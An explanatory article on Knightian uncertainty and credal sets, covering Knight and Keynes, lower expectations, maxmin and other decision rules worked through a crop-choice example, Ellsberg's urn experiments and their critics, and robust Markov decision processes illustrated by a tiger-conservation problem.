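# Knightian uncertainty and credal sets: representing ambiguity about how an environment behaves

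## Risk, Knightian uncertainty and sets of probabilities

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty in which the evidence does not fix the probabilities of the outcomes. Economists also call it ambiguity, and they contrast it with risk, where people know the probabilities or can estimate them well. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel faces risk, while a firm launching a new kind of product faces Knightian uncertainty because it has no record of similar launches from which to estimate its chance of success. The American economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921.

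The usual mathematical model of belief is a single probability distribution, which assigns each outcome one probability. A credal set is a set of distributions. It can represent the belief of someone who has grounds to say that the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.6, but nothing more precise. Statisticians, economists, philosophers, engineers and computer scientists work with credal sets, but they disagree about how an agent should use one to learn and make decisions, and about whether a rational agent needs one at all.

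### Knight and Keynes in 1921

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) wanted to explain why firms make profits. In a perfectly competitive market where everyone foresees the future, prices settle at cost and no firm makes a profit. Knight noticed that measurable hazards don't change this. A champagne maker loses a fairly steady share of bottles to bursting, so he treats the loss as a cost, like labour, and passes it on to his customers. Fire insurance likewise turns the risk of fire into a regular cost for building owners, even though none of them can say whether their own building will burn.

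Knight sorted probability judgements into three kinds by how people reach them. The first kind is calculated, as when someone works out the chance of a six from the symmetry of a die. The second kind, such as the chance that a building burns, takes statistics on many similar cases. Knight called the third kind estimates, such as the judgement a manufacturer makes when deciding whether to enlarge his works. The manufacturer forms a view of the outcome, and may even form a view of how far to trust it, but there are too few comparable enlargements for him to work out how often they fail. Knight used "risk" for the first two kinds and "uncertainty" for the third, where the situation is "in a high degree unique". He did not think the boundary was sharp, and saw every gradation between a uniform class of fire hazards and a wholly unique judgement.

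Knight wrote that in a single isolated case, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. He imagined a man who knows that an urn holds red and black balls but not how many of each, and said that this man, if he had to bet, would have to treat the colours as equally likely. Measurability mattered to Knight because nobody can pool unmeasurable uncertainties and turn them into a fixed cost. Other people later introduced the idea that a person should bet differently on an urn of unknown composition.

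John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability* in the same year. For Keynes, a probability is the degree of belief in a conclusion that a given body of evidence makes rational. In the chapter *The Measurement of Probabilities* (reissued online by Cambridge University Press in 2012), he argued that many of these degrees have no numerical value and that some pairs cannot be ranked. For example, when the barometer is high but the clouds are black, he denied that rain must be more likely than not, less likely than not, or exactly as likely as not, and he thought it reasonable to let caprice decide whether to take an umbrella. He also rejected the reply that a number exists and we just don't know it. On his account, new evidence produces a new probability rather than revealing the old one.

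Later in his book, Keynes allowed that many probabilities without an exact numerical value can still lie between numerical limits. This is the closest he or Knight came in 1921 to a credal set. Ramsey (1922) thought Keynes had exaggerated the difficulty of assigning numbers to probabilities, partly by supposing that a probability relation holds between any two propositions, even "My carpet is blue" and "Napoleon was a great general".

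### Three conditions under one name

People now use "Knightian uncertainty" for at least three conditions. A credal set directly represents only the one in which the agent can list the possible outcomes but cannot give their probabilities. For example, the agent may know that it will either rain this season or not, but have records too poor to estimate how likely rain is.

In another condition, the list of outcomes is itself incomplete. Knight briefly mentioned occurrences so revolutionary that failing to foresee them could hardly be called an error of judgement. A credal set offers little help here, because all its distributions cover the same fixed list of outcomes and none assigns any probability to an outcome missing from it. A modeller can add an entry for "something else" and give it a probability between, say, 0 and 0.1, but a decision also needs a figure for how good or bad "something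 else" would be, and nobody has one.

A set of distributions can also represent disagreement, as when one forecaster puts the chance of rain at 0.2, another puts it at 0.6, and each is quite confident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports an argument by the philosopher Isaac Levi that a set represents such a conflict better than an average does. It also gives an example in which averaging loses a judgment the experts share. Two experts agree that events X and Y are independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. In the average of their distributions, each event has probability 1/2, so independence would require that both occur with probability 1/4. The averaged probability of both is 5/18, so the events are no longer independent.

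This counts against averaging, but it is also a problem for credal sets, because a credal set by definition contains the averages of its members (the next part explains why). Turning a panel's opinions into a credal set therefore requires the further judgement that every compromise between the experts is plausible and that the truth lies within their range. The resulting interval also doesn't show whether it came from two confident experts who contradict each other or one ignorant person, since both can produce the same 0.2 to 0.6. Nor can a set of probabilities represent the experts' disagreements about what is worth having.

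### Credal sets and lower expectations

A probability distribution over a finite list of outcomes gives each outcome a nonnegative number, and the numbers add up to 1. A credal set is a nonempty, closed, convex set of such distributions. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, so an interval of probabilities from 0.2 to 0.6 includes both endpoints. Convex means that the set includes every weighted average of any two distributions in it. The usual reason for requiring convexity is that someone who considers two distributions possible, and has no view on which is more likely, has no grounds for ruling out a mixture of them. Some writers drop these conditions and allow any set of distributions.

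The term "credal set" comes from Levi. Chandler, writing on sequential choice, names Levi (1980) and the statistician Peter Walley (*Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, 1991) as the champions of the approach, though Bernard Koopman, I. J. Good and others had explored upper and lower probabilities decades before. Walley insisted on distinguishing two cases that the same interval can represent: the agent may not know which probability in the interval is correct, or there may be no correct probability, as Keynes thought in the case of the clouds and the barometer.

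The remaining definitions use the example of a grower who must choose one crop for the coming season. A hardy crop is worth 35 units of utility whatever the weather, while a thirsty crop is worth 100 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Based on the evidence, the probability of rain, *p*, is between 0.2 and 0.6.

The lower expectation of a quantity is its smallest expected value over all distributions in the credal set, and the upper expectation is the largest. In symbols, for a credal set $K$ and a quantity $f$ that takes the value $f(x)$ in outcome $x$,

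$$\underline{E}(f)=\min_{P\in K}\sum_x P(x)\,f(x).$$

The thirsty crop has an expected value of 100*p*, so its lower expectation is 20 and its upper expectation is 60.

Lower expectations do not add up as ordinary expectations do. Suppose a second crop is worth 100 only if the rains fail. Its lower expectation is 40, from the case *p* = 0.6. Someone who holds both crops gets 100 for certain, but the two lower expectations, 20 and 40, sum to only 60, because the worst probability for one crop is the best for the other. In lecture slides on the subject, de Cooman gives the general rule that the lower expectation of a sum is at least the sum of the lower expectations. For an agent who cares only about expected utility, hedging can therefore have a value under a credal set that it does not have under one distribution.

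### The single-prior alternative

A Bayesian grower uses one distribution. She lists hypotheses about *p*, gives each a weight, and averages. Suppose she considers only *p* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.6 and weights them equally. These weights are her prior. Her probability of rain is then 0.4 and the thirsty crop has an expected utility of 40, so she plants it, because 40 is more than 35. If it rains, she updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying each weight by the probability of rain under its hypothesis and rescaling the weights to add up to 1. The weight on 0.6 rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The new weights are her posterior, and her probability of rain next season is 0.5.

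A neighbour has a century of good records showing rain in 40 seasons out of 100. He also starts from a probability of 0.4, but one more wet year hardly changes it. A single prior can therefore reflect the difference between ignorance and knowledge in how beliefs respond to new evidence. That difference doesn't affect a single choice, though, and both farmers plant the thirsty crop. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, considers this perhaps the strongest form of the complaint against Bayesianism: the amount of evidence behind a belief seems to have no role in choice.

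A second complaint is that the weights depend on which quantity the prior is spread over. Suppose our grower spreads her prior evenly over all values of *p* from 0.2 to 0.6. The average is again 0.4 and she plants the thirsty crop. But she could equally spread her prior evenly over the odds against rain, (1 − *p*)/*p*, which run from 2/3 to 4. Her average probability of rain then drops to about 0.33, the thirsty crop is worth 33, and she plants the hardy one. Keynes made the same point about a substance whose volume per unit of weight lies between 1 and 3. Someone who treats equal ranges of this volume as equally likely contradicts someone who does the same for density, although both quantities describe the same fact.

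A Bayesian can reasonably reply that nobody has to choose a prior by rote, and that the grower does not need an exact one. The two crops break even at *p* = 0.35, so she only has to judge whether her average lies above or below this. The two sides disagree about whether she can base even this judgement on anything better than a whim.

### What each rule recommends

A grower who keeps the whole interval needs a rule for choosing with it. There are several, and they do not agree.

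Maxmin expected utility selects the option with the highest lower expectation. The hardy crop's lower expectation is 35 and the thirsty crop's is 20, so the grower plants the hardy crop. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized this rule in 1989. It explains some common choices that no single probability can.

The Hurwicz criterion, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, also takes the best case into account, by putting a weight α on the lower expectation and 1 − α on the upper one. With α = 1 it is the same as maxmin. The thirsty crop scores 20α + 60(1 − α) = 60 − 40α, which is more than 35 whenever α is below 0.625. The grower can't work out what α should be from the evidence about rain.

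Levi's rule can permit more than one option. An option is E-admissible if it maximises expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. The hardy crop does so for every *p* up to 0.35 and the thirsty crop for every *p* from 0.35 upwards, so both are E-admissible. Maximality, which Walley favoured, rejects an option only if a single other option has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Neither crop does better than the other under every distribution, so maximality also permits both.

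Minimax regret chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's regret is the gap between its expected utility and the best expected utility available to someone who knew *p*. The hardy crop's regret is largest when *p* is 0.6, where its expected utility is 35 and the thirsty crop's is 60, a regret of 25. The thirsty crop's regret is largest when *p* is 0.2, where its expected utility is 20 and the hardy crop's is 35, a regret of 15. The grower therefore plants the thirsty crop, because its maximum regret is smaller.

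With only two options, E-admissibility and maximality always agree, but with three they can differ. Suppose the grower can also split her field between the crops, and the extra trouble lowers her utility by 1, so that her expected utility is 16.5 + 50*p*. Splitting is not the best plan at any value of *p*: even at the break-even point of 0.35, it yields 34 against 35 for either crop alone. It is therefore not E-admissible. But it is maximal, because it beats the thirsty crop when *p* is 0.2 (26.5 against 20) and the hardy crop when *p* is 0.6 (46.5 against 35). Its largest regret is 13.5, the lowest of the three plans, so splitting is now the choice under minimax regret even though it is ruled out under Levi's rule.

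| Plan | Expected utility at *p* = 0.2 | Expected utility at *p* = 0.6 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy crop | 35 | 35 | 25 |
| Thirsty crop | 20 | 60 | 15 |
| Split field | 26.5 | 46.5 | 13.5 |

Whether the set is convex also matters here. If splitting brought a bonus of 1 instead of a cost, it would be the best plan at *p* = 0.35, and so E-admissible for a grower who holds the whole interval. It would not be E-admissible for a grower who considered only the two forecasts 0.2 and 0.6, because at each of them one of the pure crops does better. Under maxmin the two growers would rank the plans the same way, since the worst case always lies at an end of the interval.

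So two people can share the same evidence, credal set and utilities, and plant different crops without either breaking their own decision rule. They differ in their attitude to ambiguity, which under maxmin can be hard to separate from belief. Hill describes a theorem for maxmin agents with the same utility function: one is more averse to uncertainty than another exactly when her set of distributions contains the other's. If a maxmin neighbour plants the thirsty crop, we can infer that the lower limit of his interval is at least 0.35, but not whether he has seen better rainfall records or just minds ambiguity less.

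### Markov decision processes

The grower has so far made one choice, but most decisions that researchers in this field study come in sequence. The standard model for them is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a next state by chance. The transition kernel gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the environment got there. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state.

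The model discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its size, a reward two steps away for 0.81, and so on. The value of a policy from a given state is the expected sum of the discounted rewards.

Suppose that the grower's field is either sound or exhausted. On sound soil she can graze sheep, which earns 3 a year and leaves the soil as it was, or grow crops, which earns 10 and leaves the soil sound with probability *q*. An exhausted field never earns anything again. Grazing for ever is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + …, which comes to 30. The value *V* of always cropping must equal this year's 10 plus the discounted value of carrying on if the soil survives:

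$$V = 10 + 0.9\,q\,V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{10}{1-0.9\,q}.$$

If she knows that *q* is 0.8, cropping is worth about 35.7, which is more than grazing. She still doesn't know when her soil will fail. It may fail after the first harvest (one chance in five) or last for twenty years. This uncertainty is risk, meaning chance within a known kernel, and the expected value accounts for it.

Now suppose she knows only that *q* lies between 0.7 and 0.9. The value of cropping could then be anywhere from 27.0 to 52.6, and under maxmin she keeps sheep. This uncertainty is ignorance of the kernel, which differs from chance. By watching enough similar fields she could narrow the range for *q* as far as she liked, but she still would not know in which year her own soil will give out. Whether it gives out is also a fresh draw each year, but every draw uses the same unknown *q*. A Bayesian who puts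 equal weights on 0.7 and 0.9 should therefore average the two values of cropping, which gives 39.8, rather than put the average *q* of 0.8 into the formula, which gives 35.7.

Researchers call the model a robust MDP when they know only that the kernel lies within some set. In the grower's case, the set contains one kernel for each *q* from 0.7 to 0.9. If her soil weakens a little with every harvest, no fixed *q* is correct. This violates realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.

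## Ellsberg's urns: choices that no single probability explains

A grower who plants the hardy crop might be using maxmin, or she might be a Bayesian who puts the chance of rain at 0.3, and a single choice is not enough to tell which. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described pairs of choices that can distinguish the two. Many of the people he questioned chose in a way that no single probability distribution can explain.

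### Two urns and three colours

The first problem in Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* involves two urns of 100 balls each. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The other also holds only red and black balls, but the bettor doesn't know how many of each. A correct bet pays $100. Most people don't care which colour they bet on in either urn. But whether they have to bet on red or on black, they would rather draw from the 50–50 urn.

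Let *p* be the probability that such a person assigns to drawing red from the unknown urn. Her first preference implies that 1/2 > *p*, and her second that 1/2 > 1 − *p*. Adding the two inequalities gives 1 > 1, so no such *p* exists. Her attitude to risk makes no difference, because every bet has the same two prizes and an expected utility maximiser chooses the bet she thinks is more likely to win.

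The second problem needs only one urn. It holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown mix.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg asked people to choose between the first two bets and then between the last two. They commonly preferred red to black, and black or yellow to red or yellow. The first preference implies that red is more probable than black. The second implies that *P*(black) + *P*(yellow) > *P*(red) + *P*(yellow), so black is more probable than red.

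These choices violate the sure-thing principle, the second of the postulates from which the statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility in 1954. Under this principle, if two options pay the same amount in some event, the choice between them should not depend on that amount. The bets on red and on black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow, and raising both payments to $100 turns the first pair of bets into the second. Savage reasoned that the choice within each pair makes no difference if the ball is yellow, and that both pairs offer the same payoffs if it isn't. People who violate the principle can answer that the yellow balls matter to them because the black and yellow balls together make up exactly 60 of the 90. The chance of winning a bet on black is unknown, but it becomes known when the bet also pays on yellow.

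Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He put the problems to colleagues and gave them time to reconsider, because Savage had offered his postulates as rules that people would want to follow on reflection. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the postulates. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa was inclined to break them but felt guilty about it, and others broke them cheerfully. Savage himself was among those who wanted to keep their choices even though they violated the postulates. Such a sample can't show how common the pattern is, but it shows that some people who understood the postulates still chose this way. Their choices also contradict Knight, who thought such a bettor would have to treat the colours as equally likely.

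Maxmin explains the usual choices in both problems. If a win has a utility of 100 and the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3, the lower expectation is 33.3 for red and 0 for black, and it is 66.7 for black or yellow and 33.3 for red or yellow. Comparing worst outcomes instead of worst expected utilities would not separate the bets, since all four can pay nothing. The other rules in the previous part explain these choices less well. Minimax regret leaves the bettor indifferent within each pair, because every bet has a maximum regret of 33.3. E-admissibility permits both the usual choices and the opposite ones.

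### Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms

Fitting a rule to a few bets is easy. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986, published 1989) went further and worked out which general principles of preference are equivalent to following maxmin. In their framework, an option, called an act, gives the agent a lottery with known chances in each possible state of the world. Two acts can therefore be mixed. In every state, a half-and-half mixture gives the agent an even chance of getting what the first act would have given her in that state or what the second would have.

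Four of their axioms are standard. The agent can rank all acts consistently, small enough changes in the chances don't reverse a strict preference, an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and she strictly prefers some act to another. The other two are about mixtures.

Under the usual theory's independence axiom, someone who prefers *f* to *g* must also prefer a mixture of *f* with any third act *h* to the same mixture of *g* with *h*. Certainty independence requires this only when *h* is constant, meaning that it gives the same lottery in every state. To see why, suppose the agent is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from the unknown urn. If each bet is mixed half-and-half with the bet on black, the black bet is unchanged, but the red bet becomes one that wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains. Under the full axiom, she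 must also be indifferent between these mixtures, even though only one of them is ambiguous. A constant act can't offset the ambiguity of another act in this way, so mixing with one gives her less reason to change her ranking.

Uncertainty aversion is the axiom that if a decision maker is indifferent between two acts, she likes any mixture of them at least as much as either. She may strictly prefer the mixture as a hedge, for example between bets on red and black in the unknown urn.

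The theorem is that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when there are a utility function $u$ and a credal set $C$ such that she ranks every act $f$ by

$$V(f)=\min_{P\in C} E_P[u(f)].$$

The set is unique, and so is the utility function apart from its zero point and unit.

The proof constructs the set $C$ from the agent's preferences. Every act is as good as some constant lottery, whose utility becomes the act's value. By certainty independence, adding a constant to an act's utilities adds the same constant to its value, and doubling them doubles its value. By uncertainty aversion, the value of a sum of acts is at least the sum of their values, as with the thirsty crop and the crop that pays if the rains fail. For each act, there is then a probability distribution under which that act's expected utility equals its value and every other act's expected utility is at least its value. $C$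 is the smallest closed, convex set containing all these distributions.

### The set in the theorem and the evidence

The theorem starts from preferences, so it does not connect $C$ to what the agent knows. In the three-colour urn, the evidence allows any probability of black from 0 to 2/3. A maxmin agent who used this whole range would value a bet on black at zero and swap it for a bet on one marked ball out of 90. Ellsberg found that real bettors were less extreme. In his first problem, many still preferred the known urn when its winning share dropped to 49 in 100, but they switched at some point as the share fell further.

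In Ellsberg's own rule, the bettor forms a best estimate of the probabilities and has a degree of confidence in it, ρ. She scores each bet at ρ times its expected utility under the estimate plus 1 − ρ times its lowest expected utility over the distributions she finds reasonable. Suppose she estimates that the three colours are equally likely and has a confidence of 1/4. Her scores are the same as those of a maxmin agent who puts the probability of black between 1/12 and 7/12. With a confidence of 3/4, the range would be 1/4 to 5/12. So two people can look at the same urn, rule out the same compositions, and still have different sets of probabilities in Gilboa and Schmeidler's sense.

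Gilboa and Schmeidler allow the set to be read as either a generalised prior or the list of distributions possible in a statistical problem. On the second reading, their axioms support the minimax rule that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1950 for cases where no prior exists or the experimenter doesn't know it. But that reading also assumes that the agent's set coincides with the distributions her evidence leaves open. Someone who estimates a range from data and then applies maxmin to it has to defend that assumption separately, since applying maxmin to a narrower range would also satisfy the axioms.

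### Smooth ambiguity

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a model in 2005 that lies between maxmin and a single prior. The agent puts a weight μ(*P*) on each distribution *P* she considers possible, as a Bayesian would. But she passes each expected utility through an increasing function φ before she averages:

$$V(f)=\sum_P \mu(P)\,\varphi\big(E_P[u(f)]\big).$$

If φ is a straight line, she is an ordinary Bayesian. If it flattens as it rises, bad distributions hurt her more than good ones please her. Suppose she thinks the unknown urn holds either 40 or 60 red balls, with equal weights, and φ is the square root. A bet on red has an expected utility of 40 or 60. The square roots are about 6.32 and 7.75, and squaring their average, 7.04, gives her value for the bet, about 49.5. The same bet in the known urn is worth 50, so she prefers the known urn for either colour,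 but she would switch if the known urn held only 49 winning balls. Maxmin over the same two compositions values the bet at 40, and her value gets closer to 40 as φ bends more sharply.

Unlike maxmin, the model separates her beliefs, represented by the weights, from her attitude to ambiguity, represented by the curve φ. But she has to supply the weights, and people turned to sets of probabilities because they lacked grounds for such weights. She must also avoid multiplying the stages together. An even chance of 40% and 60% is a 50% chance, and if she simplifies it to that, φ no longer affects her choices.

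### What people do in the laboratory

In a 2007 experiment, Yoram Halevy tested whether people do simplify in this way by comparing bets on the unknown urn with compound lotteries, in which chance first sets the urn's composition and then picks a ball. Many people who made Ellsberg's choices also failed to treat a compound lottery as equal to a simple one with the same overall chance. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, call this failure a mathematical mistake. If the same mistake produced Ellsberg's pattern, the pattern would be a poor guide to how anyone ought to choose. But they note that Mohammed Abdellaoui and colleagues found a much weaker link between this failure and Ellsberg's choices in 2015.

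Many experiments have found a preference for known chances, but it isn't universal. Ellsberg himself met a minority who preferred the unknown urn for both colours, which no single probability can explain either. Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen surveyed the experiments in 2015 and found that people tend to avoid ambiguity when they have a moderate chance of a gain, but often seek it when the gain is unlikely or when they face losses. A maxmin agent never seeks ambiguity, so the maxmin rule fails as a general description of behaviour. The Hurwicz criterion can fit someone who seeks ambiguity if it puts enough weight on the best case, but a fixed weight can't fit someone who seeks ambiguity in some situations and avoids it in others.

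Craig Fox and Amos Tversky found in 1995 that people show ambiguity aversion when they can compare an ambiguous bet with a clear one, but not when they judge the ambiguous bet by itself. Other experimenters have given each participant several decision problems. According to a summary of this work by Kuzmics and colleagues, relatively few people choose consistently across problems, and those who do tend to be indifferent to ambiguity.

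### Raiffa's coin

Raiffa published the best-known argument against Ellsberg's choices in 1961, in the same journal issue as Ellsberg's article. It relies on a coin toss. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who criticised maxmin in a series of online posts, gives a version with simple arithmetic. Someone has weighted a coin so that it lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time. A guess costs $0.50 and pays $1.10 if it is right. In the worst case, always guessing heads yields 1.10 × 0.4 − 0.50 on average, a loss of $0.06, and always guessing tails has the same worst case. A maxmin agent (taking dollars as utility) turns down both. But if she tosses a fair coin to choose her guess, she is right half the time whichever way the weighted coin leans, and she gains 1.10 × 0.5 − 0.50 = $0.05 on average.

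She should therefore accept the bet with the toss, which is also the maxmin choice. But if the result of the toss is that she is to guess heads, her bet now has a worst case of −$0.06, and she would like to withdraw. She needs some way to commit to the bet, and until she has committed she would rather not see the result of the toss, which amounts to refusing free information.

Whether the toss removes the ambiguity depends on how she evaluates the gamble. If she considers each possible weighting of the coin separately, the toss gives her an even chance and the gamble is worth +$0.05. If she considers each result of the toss separately, she still faces an ambiguous bet and the gamble is worth −$0.06. Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework uses the first method, since it mixes acts state by state. That seems right if the coin's weighting is already fixed and the toss is independent of it, but it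 would be wrong if somebody could choose the weighting after seeing the toss.

Raiffa's argument about the three-colour urn is harder to dismiss. He imagined two tickets whose bets depend on the toss of a fair coin. Ticket A is a bet on red after heads and on black or yellow after tails. Ticket B is a bet on black after heads and on red or yellow after tails. Someone with the usual preferences would rather hold A whichever way the coin lands. Yet whatever the colour of the ball, each ticket wins on exactly one side of the coin. Both therefore give a 50% chance of $100, so there is no reason to prefer either.

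Ellsberg answered in his doctoral thesis that the tickets changed the problem. He had already pointed out that his subjects could not choose a colour and an urn freely and didn't know in advance which bets he would offer, so they could not use a plan involving a coin. This defends their choices but doesn't explain how a person can prefer A on either result of the toss and still be indifferent before it. A maxmin agent has to say that the parts of ticket B hedge each other, and that she loses the hedge when the coin lands.

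Kuzmics and colleagues asked 364 people to make a single bet each. One urn held 49 white and 51 red balls, and the other held 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown mix. Participants could bet on white, green or yellow, and 202 of them could instead let a coin choose between green and yellow after the draw. White wins 49% of the time, and no single probability can justify betting on it, because at least one of green and yellow must have a probability of 50% or more. When the coin is available, maxmin and similar models also rule out white, since the coin wins 50% of the time.

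Some participants first watched short videos. One explained that the coin wins half the time whichever colour is drawn. The other explained that neither result of the toss gives a known chance of winning. Participants without the coin option heard about an imaginary toss instead.

| Videos shown | Chose white, no coin option | Chose white, coin option | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% | 26% |
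| Hedging argument only | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| Opposing argument only | not run | 41% | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% | 55% |

The videos added no information about the payoffs, so Kuzmics and colleagues infer that many people had not fully understood the bets from the standard description. They also see some support for ambiguity aversion as a considered attitude, because after both videos people chose white more often where ambiguity models allow it and less often where they don't. The evidence for this second conclusion is weaker. Without the coin option, the rise from 45% to 58% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.142), and the hedging video alone lowered the share to 27%. The gap between 58% and 23% is large, but the researchers decided to test it only after seeing the data. Also, 23% still chose white when a better option was available, which neither expected utility nor maxmin can explain.

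### The least favourable prior

A Bayesian can sometimes do exactly what a maxmin agent does. Suppose a Bayesian gives equal weight to the two possible weightings of Soares's coin. She expects to earn $0.05 from guessing heads, $0.05 from guessing tails, and no more from any other plan. Every other prior would let her do better, by leaning towards the likelier side. Statisticians call hers the least favourable prior, because it makes the best available plan worth as little as possible. Its $0.05 is also what the fair toss guarantees, and this is no coincidence. Under mild conditions the minimax theorem gives

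$$\max_{\pi}\min_{P\in K}E_P[u(\pi)]=\min_{P\in K}\max_{\pi}E_P[u(\pi)],$$

where $K$ is the credal set and $\pi$ ranges over all plans, including those that use a coin. Kuzmics and colleagues draw a related conclusion from a theorem of Wald's: an agent who can randomise and stick to the result never makes a choice that expected utility rules out, as long as she also obeys one of the standard ambiguity models.

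The two agents still differ, because the least favourable prior changes with the options on offer. When the grower compares the hardy crop with the thirsty one, the least favourable chance of rain is 0.2. When she compares the hardy crop with one that pays only if the rains fail, it is 0.6. In Ellsberg's urn, the least favourable prior has few black balls for the choice between red and black and few yellow balls for the second choice, but the urn can't be short of both.

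A suspicious Bayesian could still make both choices. If she thinks that whoever offers a bet has stocked the urn against her, she will treat the offer of a bet on black as evidence that there are few black balls, and the offer of a bet on red or yellow as evidence that there are few yellow ones. This explanation needs only one prior, but that prior has to cover the motives of the person offering the bets.

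Letting people choose their own colour weakens the explanation that they suspect a rigged urn. In the experiment with the white balls, participants without a coin could bet on either green or yellow, and 45% still chose white before any video. Green was three times as popular as yellow, so an experimenter trying to save money would have stocked the urn with yellow. But anyone suspicious enough to work this out should have bet on yellow.

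Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein made a broader version of the argument in 2009. They suggested that people carry into the laboratory habits that serve them well against real opponents. Their main charge, though, was that an ambiguity-averse agent may turn down free information or, after learning something, abandon a plan she thought best or let outcomes that can no longer happen affect her choice. Al-Najjar and Weinstein considered all of these irrational and concluded that Ellsberg's choices are better seen as mistakes than as preferences for theorists to build into their models.

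Marciano Siniscalchi replied that an agent who foresees her change of mind can plan around it, like someone who keeps no sweets in the house, so it may be sensible for her to turn down information. This is a fair answer to the charge of incoherence, but it implies that ambiguity aversion can leave her worse off when she makes choices in sequence. Gilboa, Schmeidler and Andrew Postlewaite have defended departures from Savage on other grounds. They argue that a rational person should be able to give reasons for her beliefs, and that she has none for a prior picked only to satisfy the postulates.

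Soares answered this kind of argument by saying that ignorance of the chances is just a limitation of the reasoner, who still has to act and should use her best estimate, however rough. But she doesn't need an estimate just to act, since maxmin also leads to an action. He and Raiffa do establish that assuming the worst case needs as much justification as adopting a prior. A person who cannot defend 0.5 as the chance of heads may find it just as hard to defend acting as though it were 0.4 when she guesses heads and 0.6 when she guesses tails.

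## A tiger population: transition probabilities known only as ranges

Unlike Ellsberg's bettors, who made each bet once, a conservation group protecting tigers has to choose again every year, and each choice affects whether any tigers will be left the next year. An MDP can model this problem, but it requires exact transition probabilities for every action, and the group may have them for only some.

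This simplified example is loosely based on work by Iadine Chadès and colleagues on when to stop managing threatened species. A conservation group knows whether a local population of Sumatran tigers is extant or extinct. Each year it can pay for anti-poaching patrols or spend the money elsewhere. Patrols keep poaching low, which makes the population fairly predictable, with a 0.06 chance of dying out in any year. Without patrols, the tigers' survival depends heavily on how well connected their core subpopulations are. The group estimates the yearly chance of extinction at 0.2 if connectivity is 25% and 0.08 if it is 50%. But connectivity is hard to measure and changes with conditions such as the abundance of prey, so the group can say only that the chance is between 0.08 and 0.2.

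### The robust Bellman equation

A robust MDP can represent this by giving each state *s* and action *a* its own credal set *P*(*s*, *a*) of distributions over next states. The set for patrolled tigers contains a single distribution, while the set for unpatrolled tigers contains one for every chance of extinction from 0.08 to 0.2. The worst distribution for each state and action can then be chosen independently, a condition called rectangularity.

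In infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and choice by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, the same model is called a "crisp supra-MDP". "Crisp" means the sets are ordinary credal sets rather than one of the theory's generalisations of them. "Supra" refers to the supremum, because infra-Bayesian writers state this model in terms of losses, so the worst case is the largest expected loss.

Under maxmin, the value *V*(*s*) of a state is the highest expected total of discounted rewards that the agent can guarantee from that state onwards. It satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

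$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

Here *r*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate reward and γ is the discount factor. For each action, the agent adds the immediate reward to the discounted lower expectation of the next state's value, then picks the action with the highest total. If every set contains just one distribution, this is the ordinary Bellman equation for an MDP.

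*V* appears on both sides of the equation, so the usual way to find it is robust value iteration. The agent guesses a value for every state, computes the right-hand side from those guesses, and repeats with the results as her new guesses. To prove that this converges, Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, compares two sets of guesses. Suppose they differ by at most *d* in any state. For a given action and distribution, the expected values of the next state also differ by at most *d*, and discounting reduces this to γ*d*. Taking the minimum over distributions and then the maximum over actions cannot raise this bound, so each round shrinks the distance between the guesses to at most γ times what it was. A round leaves the true *V* unchanged, so the guesses converge to it. The solution is also unique, because a round would have to bring two different solutions closer together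 while leaving both unchanged, which is impossible.

The equation also gives an optimal policy that is stationary, meaning that the action depends only on the current state. In each state, the agent takes an action that attains the maximum. Whichever distribution in the set applies, her reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state is then at least *V*(*s*). Applying this bound year after year shows that her expected total is also at least *V*(*s*).

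No other policy can guarantee more. Each state and action has a distribution in its set that minimises the expected value of the next state. Together these distributions form a single kernel, and in the ordinary MDP with that kernel no policy earns more than *V*(*s*), even if it uses the whole history. Grand-Clément also shows that when every state and action has its own set, the agent never needs to randomise and the sets don't have to be convex.

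### Whether to pay for patrols

The example comes without payoffs, so the following ones are assumptions. Each year with tigers is worth 1, patrols cost 0.5 a year, the discount factor is 0.95, and extinction is permanent and worth nothing from then on. The value *V* of an extant population then satisfies

$$V=\max\{\,0.5+0.95\times0.94\,V,\;\;1+0.95\times0.8\,V\,\}.$$

The first option is to patrol. The second is to do nothing, which in the worst case carries a 0.2 chance of extinction. Patrolling every year is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.893), or about 4.67. Skipping patrols for one year and then resuming them is worth 1 + 0.76 × 4.67, or about 4.55, in the worst case, so the robust policy is to patrol.

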